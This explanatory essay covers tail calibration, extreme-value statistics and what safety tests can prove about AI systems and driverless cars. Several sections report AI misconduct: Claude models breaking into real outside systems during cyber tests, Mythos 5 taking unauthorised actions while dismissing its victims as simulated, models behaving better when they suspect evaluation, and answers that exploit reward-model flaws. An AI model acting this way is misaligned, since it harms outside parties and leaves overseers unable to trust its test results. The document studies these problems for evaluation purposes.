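Z is the forecast probability, given that the threshold is passed, of an outcome no larger than the one observed. If the forecasts are right about severity, the values of Z spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecast tail is too light, they cluster near 1. Comparing the forecast and true chances of some fixed excess over the threshold would be less informative, because as the threshold rises, both chances can approach 0 or both can approach 1. The difference between them then vanishes even when the tails are very different.

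These checks detect the error that proper scores can miss. When the hospital's forecast leaves out the heavy-tailed cuts, its occurrence ratio is about 2 at 12 hours and 1,100 at 20 hours. The hospital can also use the ratio to see which way the forecast is wrong and by how much, which it can't learn from a ranking of scores. But estimating the ratio still requires data from the tail.

Ordinary calibration does not guarantee tail calibration. Suppose an outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A forecaster tosses a coin each time and announces either an even spread from −1 to 1 or an even spread from 0 to 2. The two biases cancel, so outcomes fall below the forecast's 10 per cent point 10 per cent of the time, below its 20 per cent point 20 per cent of the time, and so on. The forecaster passes the standard calibration check for full distributions. But the true probability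 of an outcome above 0.99 is 1 per cent, while the forecast probability is either 0.5 or 50.5 per cent, an average of 25.5 per cent. The occurrence ratio, which is the true probability divided by the average forecast probability, is about 0.04.

#### The misinformed forecaster

A forecaster can also be right about how often extremes happen but wrong about how severe they are. Allen, Koh and colleagues show this with a "misinformed forecaster". In the hospital example, suppose each power cut has its own repair rate Δ₁, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance γ, and its length is exponential with mean 1/Δ₁. The forecaster reads the fault report for a different cut, whose rate Δ₂ is drawn independently from the same distribution, and forecasts an exponential length with mean 1/Δ₂.

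The average forecast probability of a cut longer than t hours equals the true one, because both rates have the same distribution:

E[e^(−Δ₁t)] = E[e^(−Δ₂t)] = (1 + γt)^(−1/γ).

The occurrence ratio is exactly one at every threshold. With γ = 1/4, for example, one cut in 256 lasts more than 12 hours, and the average forecast probability of such a cut is also 1/256.

However, most cuts that last more than 12 hours have slow repairs, and the forecaster does not know which repairs will be slow. Cuts that pass 12 hours last another 5.3 hours on average, but the forecasts imply 1.3. About 81 per cent of these extra times are longer than the forecast median, when half should be. That share approaches 100 per cent as the threshold rises.

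Passing only the severity check is not enough either. A forecaster who gives every extreme outcome a tenth of its true probability has perfectly spread values of Z but an occurrence ratio of 10. If the forecaster always issues the same distribution, the occurrence check alone is enough, because a ratio that approaches one at all high thresholds also determines the relative frequency of different severities.

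As with ordinary calibration, a forecaster who ignored the fault reports and always gave the long-run distribution of power cuts would pass both checks. To detect such a forecaster, Allen, Koh and colleagues suggest grouping the cases by what the forecaster could have known, such as the type of fault, and repeating the checks within each group.

#### Rain, wind and heat

In practice, they plot the combined ratio

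R(u) = (number of outcomes above t with Z ≤ u) / (sum of forecast probabilities of exceeding t)

against u. A tail-calibrated forecast should stay close to the diagonal. The height of the curve at u = 1 is the occurrence ratio. A curve below the diagonal can mean that the forecasts understate severity or overstate frequency, so they also plot the two checks separately.

They applied these plots to 81,548 one-day forecasts of precipitation at 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The raw ensemble consisted of 51 runs of a physics-based weather model and gave zero probability to any amount above its wettest run. They compared it with a smoothed version and two statistical corrections trained with the CRPS, one assuming a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution.

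Both corrections looked much more reliable than the raw ensemble by ordinary standards. The logistic correction had the better CRPS by about 1 per cent, so anyone choosing by average score would have picked it. But above thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, its tails were clearly too light, while the extreme value forecasts stayed close to the diagonal.

Formal tests support the contrast, although the extreme value forecasts did not fully pass them. At 10 and 15 millimetres, every other method had p-values near zero on both checks. The extreme value forecasts had the following p-values.

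| Threshold | Occurrence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

At each threshold, one of the two checks gives some evidence of miscalibration. The tests also assume that cases are independent, but nearby stations often get rain from the same storm.

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* found a similar problem with wind forecasts at 124 British stations. Models trained on the CRPS were well calibrated overall, but their tails were unreliable at wind speeds above 12.5 metres per second, and more flexible neural networks did not solve this. Penalising tail miscalibration when training the simplest model reduced it by 65 per cent, but increased overall miscalibration by 187 per cent and made the CRPS about 5 per cent worse.

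A model can get the tail right without such a penalty. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, applied the same checks to forecasts of heat over land in 2022. For temperatures above the local record, WeatherNext2, an AI model trained on the CRPS, had an occurrence ratio of about 0.97 three days ahead. The raw physics-based ensemble had a ratio of 1.48, meaning it predicted far too few records. The AI models also predicted severity accurately.

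Even in this favourable case, the CRPS did not show which forecasts had reliable tails. WeatherGen, another AI model, had a CRPS 17 per cent better than the raw ensemble's, and a statistically corrected version of the ensemble had one 14 per cent better. For record heat, WeatherGen had an occurrence ratio of about 0.95, but the corrected ensemble had 0.72, so its forecasts implied 39 per cent more records than occurred. The corrected ensemble did as well as the AI models on the share of records missed altogether, because that measure does not penalise false alarms.

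### Zhou's test on toxic language

Two AI models might have the same average toxicity but differ in how extreme their worst outputs are. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested whether the tail-shape parameter ξ reveals such differences, partly in response to a proof that the tail of a reward model's errors affects how badly training against it can go wrong.

Zhou tested four open-weight language models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each model completed 30,000 text openings from the public RealToxicityPrompts dataset, and the Detoxify classifier gave every completion a probability of being toxic. Zhou hypothesised that some pair of models would match in mean toxicity and in tail average (the mean of the worst tenth of scores) but differ in ξ by more than 0.10.

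Before the full runs, Zhou committed to five gates that any comparison had to pass:

1. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in means lies within ±0.10, measured in logits, ln(s/(1 − s)) for a score s.
2. The interval for the difference in tail averages lies within ±0.20 on the same scale.
3. Each model has enough exceedances, with a minimum of 500.
4. The generalised Pareto fit has an Anderson–Darling p-value above 0.05 for both models.
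5. Each estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentile points.

A pair that passed would count as different only if the confidence intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

#### How many exceedances it takes

With n exceedances, an estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√n, and the difference between two such estimates has √2 times that. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference Δξ at the 5 per cent significance level, Δξ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

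n ≥ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)².

Detecting a difference of 0.10 with ξ near zero requires about 1,570 exceedances per model, or 31,400 prompts per model if the threshold is the 95th percentile. Halving the difference quadruples the requirement to about 6,280 exceedances.

In a pilot, Zhou ran Qwen on 2,000 prompts, with and without random noise added to its internal representation of the input, which gave only 100 exceedances in each condition. The estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 with it, and both fits passed the Anderson–Darling test. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. By the standard-error formula, the pilot difference of 0.28 had a standard error of about 0.25, so sampling error could account for it.

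#### Heavy tails that came from the scale

In the full runs, fits to the raw toxicity probabilities with the threshold at the 95th percentile gave ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, which would indicate very heavy tails, but a probability cannot exceed 1. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026) fits tails to similarity scores, which also cannot exceed 1, and excludes positive values of ξ because they would imply an impossible power law. Three of Zhou's four fits failed the Anderson–Darling test. For Mistral-Nemo, raising the threshold to the 99th percentile changed the estimate of ξ from 1.21 to −1.01.

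Zhou then converted the scores to logits, which have no upper limit, and refitted them at the 99th percentile. The estimates were −0.004 for Qwen, −0.055 and −0.099 for the smaller and larger Llama models, and −0.179 for Mistral-Nemo. All four fits passed and no longer showed heavy tails.

The same tail can look heavy at low scores and bounded at high ones. Suppose the logits have an exponential tail with scale σ. When a score s is small, its logit is close to ln s, so the probability of exceeding s falls off as s^(−1/σ), a power law with ξ = σ. When s is close to 1, its logit is close to −ln(1 − s), so the probability falls off as (1 − s)^(1/σ), a bounded tail with ξ = −σ. With σ near 1, the estimate of ξ would move from about 1 to about −1 as the threshold rose, much as it did for Mistral-Nemo. The value of ξ therefore depends on the scale of the scores as well as on the model, even though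 changing the scale leaves the order of the outputs unchanged.

#### One matched pair

Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale at five thresholds from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th, Qwen and the larger Llama model passed the first four gates and differed in ξ by 0.139, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. No pair succeeded at any other threshold. Qwen's estimate at the 97th percentile also failed the stability gate because it differed by more than 0.05 from its estimates at the 95th and 99th. An analyst who had tried only the 97th percentile could have published a false discovery.

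Zhou made the final comparison at the 99th percentile, where all four Pareto fits passed. Only Qwen and the larger Llama model matched in both mean and tail average. Their estimates of ξ differed by 0.095, just below the required 0.10, and the confidence intervals overlapped. In this experiment, tail shape added no information beyond the mean and tail average.

That is weak evidence that the two tails have the same shape. At the 99th percentile, 30,000 prompts leave only about 300 exceedances, fewer than the third gate's minimum. By Zhou's formula, a sample of that size can reliably detect only differences in ξ of about 0.23 or more. For the hospital, an error of 0.1 in ξ moved the one-in-a-million power cut from 13.8 hours to 22.5, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference that matters. Zhou reports that no effect was detected, without claiming that there is none, and acknowledges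 choosing the final threshold after seeing the data.

The evidence that the gates prevent false positives is stronger. In simulations where the true ξ was the same for both models, the two final criteria found a difference in at most 4 per cent of trials. With 1,500 exceedances per model, they detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90 per cent of trials, but a difference of 0.10 in only about 46 per cent. Zhou has not yet found a real dataset on which the full procedure accepts a difference.

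A second measure of severity failed for another reason. Zhou scored the same completions by how improbable Qwen found their text, a quantity with no upper limit. No model's scores fitted a generalised Pareto curve at any of the three thresholds tested. The most extreme completions included fragments of computer code, website boilerplate and odd formatting instructions, so the tail mixed different kinds of text, a problem that rescaling the scores cannot fix.

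### Clusters and failures without a scale

Such sample-size formulas assume independent exceedances. In time series, extremes often come in clusters, and Belzile and Davison found that ignoring this can strongly bias return levels. Tests of AI systems can have the same problem if many prompts share a template, because a weakness one exposes will probably appear in the others. If failures came in groups of ten near-copies, 1,570 exceedances would carry about as much information as 157 independent ones, and the smallest difference in ξ that the test could reliably detect would rise from 0.10 to about 0.32.

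Some disasters have no severity scale. For example, an AI agent either publishes a hospital's encryption key or does not. An analyst has no excesses to fit a curve to, so ξ has no meaning, and tail calibration reduces to comparing the stated probability of a leak with how often leaks happen.

A developer can instead use a continuous measure of how close each input comes to causing the failure, such as the probability the model assigns to the harmful response. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that such a measure is informative even when no test produces a failure. But the developer then needs evidence that the inputs with the highest values do the most harm. The toxicity classifier Detoxify gave a fictional death threat, a football supporter's rant and a quoted argument scores within 0.003 of one another, all above 0.995. A tail fitted to those scores would describe the classifier's confidence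 that a text is toxic, not how much harm the text could do.

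## What a test without failures can establish

A developer can set fit scores aside and count failures directly. Suppose a system runs n times without failing, in conditions that are an independent random sample of those in actual use. If each run has a probability p of failure, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. A system with any higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95 per cent of such tests. Solving for p gives

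p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln 0.05/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It doesn't require assumptions about the shape of the tail or an estimate of the data's entropy, so it can certify a failure rate where a held-out score cannot. But certifying a low rate takes many runs. The 24 safe Shuttle flights before the Challenger accident supported an upper bound of 11.7 per cent, or about 1 in 9. To support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, which would take 820 years at one flight a day.

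In the early 1990s, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA and, separately, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used this kind of arithmetic to argue that testing alone could not establish the reliability of flight-control software. Aviation usually aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing that rate would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for driverless cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse.

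### What Waymo's mileage can bound

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven almost that far by the end of June 2026, with 271.3 million miles covered without a human driver. Its published rates imply three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With three failures, the upper bound on the crash rate is about 7.75/n instead of 3/n, or one such crash per 35 million miles. The human rate is one per 4.7 million, so the fleet's record supports a strong claim about serious crashes.

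In three cities the cars had no serious crashes at all, and the rule of three applies directly.

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

All three records are perfect, but Atlanta's would not be surprising even if the cars there were as dangerous as human drivers.

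The death rate is harder to bound. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone. Even if its cars had driven all those miles without a death, the upper bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the rate of road deaths in the RAND calculation.

The mileage also combines driving by many versions of the software. If one version drove a million miles without a serious crash before it was replaced, that record would only bound its rate of serious crashes at 3 per million miles, about 14 times the human rate. For a fault that could disable many cars at once, such as a bad update, the number of independent trials is closer to the number of updates than to the number of miles. The company uses a separate safety case, not the mileage, to decide whether a version is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured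 argument with evidence about the system's design and testing.

The comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on roads mapped in advance. Within those conditions, an outside study of about 50 million miles also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

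### Kaur's evidential ceiling

An upper bound does not tell a regulator how far a clean record should change their mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Either the model has an elevated harm rate p, or it has an acceptable rate rp, where r is between 0 and 1. A clean run of n independent prompts multiplies the odds of elevated risk by the likelihood ratio

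Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

Kaur calls the largest change in these odds that a single result can produce, within a fixed testing budget, the evidential ceiling. When the evidence is for safety and the prompts are fixed in advance, a clean run reaches the ceiling, since each failure shifts the odds towards elevated risk. To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, a clean run needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r)).

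The table takes the acceptable rate to be half the elevated one.

| Elevated harm rate | Factor by which 520 clean prompts cut the odds | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut them tenfold | Prompts to cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.30 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

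AdvBench, a popular benchmark, has 520 prompts. A clean run on it is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1 per cent, but only weak evidence for a rate of 0.05 per cent over one of 0.1 per cent. In the második case, Λ₀ is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a probability of 44 per cent afterwards. If 100,000 prompts is the most that anyone can run, a clean result cannot halve the odds of an elevated rate below about 1.4 in 100,000 when the alternative is half that rate.

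The required factor depends on the stakes. If an unsafe release would do a hundred times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and both hypotheses seem equally likely at the start, the developer should wait until the odds that the release is unsafe have fallen a hundredfold.

By the same formula, if the elevated rate is 0.1 per cent, one harmful output in 520 raises the odds of elevated risk by a factor of 1.54, which is more than a clean run lowers them. If the elevated rate is 1 per cent, a single harmful output is evidence for the lower rate, because the elevated rate would have produced about five. At an elevated rate of about 1.3 in 1,000, a single failure raises the odds by the same factor as a clean run lowers them.

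These figures depend on two questionable choices. The likelihood ratio compares only two rates, and both may be wrong. A clean run of 520 has a 0.5 per cent chance if the true rate is 1 per cent and a 7 per cent chance if it is 0.5 per cent, so such a result would suggest that the true rate is lower than either. The limit of 100,000 prompts is also an assumption. A developer who could run 100 million independent prompts would lower the boundary to about 1.4 in 100 million. Kaur doesn't claim to know which catastrophic harms lie below the boundary, since nobody has good estimates of their rates.

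#### Eight test suites

Kaur then checked eight widely used suites against these requirements, using only their sizes and assumed harm rates. If a new model cut the harm rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the chance of detecting the improvement would range from 15 per cent with XSTest (250 prompts) to 59 per cent with a version of SafetyBench (2,100 questions). An 80 per cent chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

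Bounding one model's harm rate takes less data than comparing two models. A model with a harm rate of 1 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. At a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, a 95 per cent chance of a failure requires 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites contains. A model with that rate would complete AdvBench without a failure 59 per cent of the time.

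A perfect score on XSTest or SafetyBench would not bound the rate of harmful outputs, however many items the test had. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

#### Better elicitation

Adding prompts is often an inefficient way to gain evidence. Suppose a test provokes harm with probability q₁ if the model is unsafe and q₀ if it is acceptably safe. Each independent test that provokes no harm multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). In an illustration by Kaur, a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, so one failed attempt by the team would divide those odds by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match that if an unsafe model produced harm on 0.1 per cent of prompts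 and an acceptably safe one on 0.05 per cent.

How much evidence a failed campaign provides depends on the team's success rate against safe models as well as unsafe ones. If the team also succeeded against 85 per cent of safe models, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than one by the more discriminating team. The developer therefore has to measure the procedure's success rate on a model known to be unsafe and estimate its rate on safe ones. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because the attackers choose prompts based on earlier responses.

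An older example shows how much elicitation can matter. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a set of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. They conclude that evaluations put a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper bound.

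### What counts as a trial and as a failure

The rule of three assumes n independent trials, so prompts that share a template count for less here too. If prompts come in groups of m and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the effective number of prompts is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If prompts come in groups of 25 and results within each group have a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29 per cent of the number of prompts. In the extreme case, all the prompts in a group pass or fail together. If 520 prompts form 52 such groups of ten, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57 to 5.6 per cent.

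Sometimes a run gives the system no real opportunity to fail. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to take part. A model that refuses a task cannot sabotage it, so a refusal should not count as a trial the model passed.

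The bound also depends on how many of the failures the developer detects. If a detector catches a share d of them, a test of n trials with no detected failures bounds the true rate at about 3/(nd), so a detector that misses nine in ten failures makes the bound ten times higher. UK AISI used an automated monitor to count cheating by models, and treated the totals as lower bounds because the monitor could miss cases.

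Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how both problems affect a very large count. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. It found three, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Four incidents in 481 million runs is about one in 120 million, but most of those runs are weak evidence about the risk. The first stage of the scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million, and all four incidents came from tests built by one outside partner.

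The rate is much higher in tests where a break-in was possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines 43 runs in which UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. That rate is about 25 million times the one from the wider scan. The model and the definition of an incident differ between the two counts, but much of the gap surely comes from how often the systems had both a reason and an opportunity to break in.

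### From test conditions to conditions of use

A clean test bounds the failure rate only for the distribution of cases in the test. If a model fails only on one kind of request, and that kind is very rare in the test but common in use, the model can pass the test and still fail often in use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against the real queries. The benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

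Developers can sometimes correct for a known difference. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when one set of tests can cover many environments, such as the mix of requests at different hospitals. The evaluator draws cases from a single test distribution q. To estimate the average loss in environment i, the evaluator multiplies each result by pᵢ(z)/q(z), where pᵢ(z) is the probability of case z in that environment. This gives the right answer on average, because

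E_q[(pᵢ(z)/q(z)) · loss(z)] = E_pᵢ[loss(z)].

Large weights make the estimate noisy. If losses lie between 0 and 1, its variance per case is at most

E_q[(pᵢ(z)/q(z))²] = 1 + χ²(pᵢ‖q),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The best test distribution makes the largest of these divergences as small as possible, and that smallest value is the χ² radius, V. Wu and colleagues prove that the evaluator can estimate the average loss in all m environments to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, using a number of tests proportional to

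(1 + V) · ln(m/δ) / ε².

If the hospitals had no kinds of request in common, V would be m − 1, and sharing the tests would save nothing. Suppose instead that each hospital receives an even mix of half the requests in a common pool. If the evaluator draws evenly from the whole pool, every weight is either 0 or 2, so V is at most 1. Covering a thousand hospitals with 95 per cent confidence then takes only about twice as many tests as covering five. They also prove that the dependence on V is unavoidable for any evaluator who draws from a fixed distribution, provided no environment gives very rare cases vastly more weight than the test does.

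A small χ² radius is much less helpful for rare failures. Let b be the failure rate under the test distribution and f the rate in use. Reducing each case to whether a failure occurred cannot increase the divergence, so

(f − b)² / (b(1 − b)) ≤ V, and therefore f ≤ b + √(V · b(1 − b)).

Three million clean tests bound b at 1 in a million. With V equal to 1, the failure rate in use could still be 1 in 1,000, if the inputs that cause failure are a thousand times as common in use as in the test. A limit on the weights themselves gives a much better guarantee. If no input is more than twice as common in use as in the test, f is at most twice b. An evaluator who wants to certify that failures are rare therefore needs to know the largest ratio between how common an input is in use and in the test, which is hard to establish when users are looking for failures.

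### Models that recognise tests

An AI model can also change its behaviour because it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that in tests by UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. The model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. More recently, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

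A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for a safety bound only if it affects what the model does. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an automated judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

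peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a direct experiment on the closely related Claude Fable 5.2. In an environment that tempts models to cheat, the researcher added a line telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and the author calls it tentative, but a fivefold change from one sentence is hard to dismiss.

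In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96 per cent of tests, only about 21 prompts in a clean run of 520 reveal anything about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound rises from 0.57 per cent to about 13 per cent. The real effect is probably smaller, since a model that considers the possibility of a test may still act as it would in use, but nobody can say how much smaller without measuring it.

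Improvements also become harder to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated UK AISI's hacking exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the improvement.

When a model suspects a test, failures keep more of their value as evidence than clean results do. In the original exercise and in simulated repeats, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends treating bad behaviour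 as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer who follows this advice would still be wrong to take clean results at face value, because a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well.

### Errors on a few untested inputs

Even a test that perfectly matches use cannot establish that a system never fails, or that it fails on at most a certain number of inputs. Wu and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits, simple programs that turn a string of n bits into a yes or no. Let "yes" mean a failure. The evaluator wants to count the failing inputs to within M, and can submit any inputs and see the answers but cannot look inside the circuit.

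The proof uses two possibilities. Either the circuit never fails, or it fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs in a random position. An evaluator who makes T queries hits the block with probability at most

T(2M + 1)/2ⁿ.

If the chance of seeing a failure is at most a quarter, the evaluator sees none at least three-quarters of the time in either case. No estimate is close enough to both zero and 2M + 1, so whatever estimate the evaluator gives after seeing no failures is wrong in at least one case. If the two cases are equally likely, the evaluator is wrong at least three-eighths of the time.

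There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs, for example, so an evaluator who makes a billion queries still cannot reliably distinguish a circuit with no failures from one with 201. Choosing queries in light of earlier answers doesn't help, because the answers are all the same until the evaluator finds a failure. The faulty circuit isn't especially complicated either, because it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers.

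If users supplied inputs at random, they would encounter one of the 201 failures about once in 5.5 billion uses, which would not matter for many purposes. But an attacker who had planted the block would know where to find it, and a developer who relied on the clean test would have no warning. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but have proved this one only for circuits.

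### Avoiding the 1/p cost

The plain tests above all need a number of runs proportional to 1/p. Importance sampling can reduce this number by running dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correcting for it. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a method for vehicles and drones. A statistical model is fitted to early tests to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. The tester then draws some cases from the suspected failure region and the rest from normal operation, weights each result by how likely the case would have been in normal operation, and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate.

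Suppose a car's control system fails once in a million drives, and all the failures fall within a set of conditions that occurs once in 100,000 drives. A tester draws half of 2,000 cases from that set and half from normal driving. About 100 of the tests fail, and each has a weight of about 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is

100 × 0.00002 / 2,000 = 1 in a million,

with a standard error of about 10 per cent. Plain sampling would need 100 million drives for the same precision.

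However, the estimate depends on how well the tester knows where failures occur. Only the 1,000 cases from normal driving test for failures outside the suspected region, and if they reveal none there, the tester can only conclude that the remaining failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. DNV reports that the method gave tighter bounds than plain sampling for a simulated car and a simulated drone, and lists the method's assumptions, including that the simulator is realistic and that the distribution of normal operation is correct.

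Knowing a system's structure can remove the need to test rare cases. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among some chosen bits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an engineer knows that a circuit computes some parity function, a wrong one has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 random tests. Similarly, if engineers know that a car's stopping distance never falls as its speed rises, a test at top speed covers all lower speeds. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for the harmful outputs of a language model, where a small change in wording can turn a refusal into an answer.

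A formal proof goes further by establishing that a system meets a precise specification for every permitted input. The effort required depends on the complexity of the system and the specification, not on how rare the failures are. The circuit whose failures a billion queries missed would be easy to analyse this way, because an engineer who could read its design would see the two numbers where the failing block starts and ends.

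The guarantee covers only what is in the specification. Engineers can specify that a trading program never places an order above $1 million, or that an AI agent cannot read the file with a hospital's encryption key. They have no comparable definition of harmful medical advice. The installed system must also match the one in the proof. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Even a sound proof that the test environment blocked outside connections when correctly configured would not have prevented the break-ins.

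## Reward models under selection and training

Developers test reward models on typical answers and then use them to find unusual ones. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N candidate answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In training, the developer adjusts the language model until it writes high-scoring answers. Both methods favour answers that the reward model scores highly, and its errors on those answers can differ from its errors on ordinary ones.

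### The best-of-N identity

Let u be an answer's quantile in the reward model's ranking, so that an answer with u = 0.99 outscores 99 per cent of the answers the language model might write to the same prompt. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that quantile. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build their analysis on a standard formula for the expected true quality of the selected answer:

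V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du.

A candidate at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 candidates all rank below it, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N candidates could win, which gives the factor N. The formula depends only on ranks, so rescaling the scores without changing their order does not change the result.

With one candidate, every quantile has equal weight. With 64, the top 1 per cent of answers has 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47 per cent, of the weight. Suppose a language model writes computer programs, and the chance that a program works equals its quantile u, except that the top 1 per cent of programs exploit a flaw in the reward model and never work. Then

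V(N) = N/(N + 1) · 0.99^(N+1).

| Candidates (N) | Selected program works, with the flaw | Selected program works, without the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 50% |
| 10 | 81% | 91% |
| 64 | 51% | 98% |
| 256 | 8% | more than 99% |

The flaw halves the success rate at N = 64 but lowers the reward model's ranking accuracy only from 83.3 to 81.4 per cent. A developer comparing reward models on a leaderboard would therefore see little difference between a model with the flaw and one without it.

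The weight N u^(N−1) is never more than N, so selection can make any kind of answer at most N times as common as it was among the candidates. If one candidate in a million is harmful, at most 64 in a million answers are harmful after best-of-64 selection.

Gui and colleagues also work out what one more candidate is worth:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

The new candidate moves the selection past quantile u only if the first N candidates all fell below u and the new one lands above it. This has probability u^N (1 − u), which is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the value of another candidate depends mainly on whether Q is still rising near that quantile. V can therefore fall only if Q falls somewhere. If Q has a single peak, so does V, and a developer can safely stop at the first N where another candidate brings no gain.

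### How the tail of the errors decides the outcome

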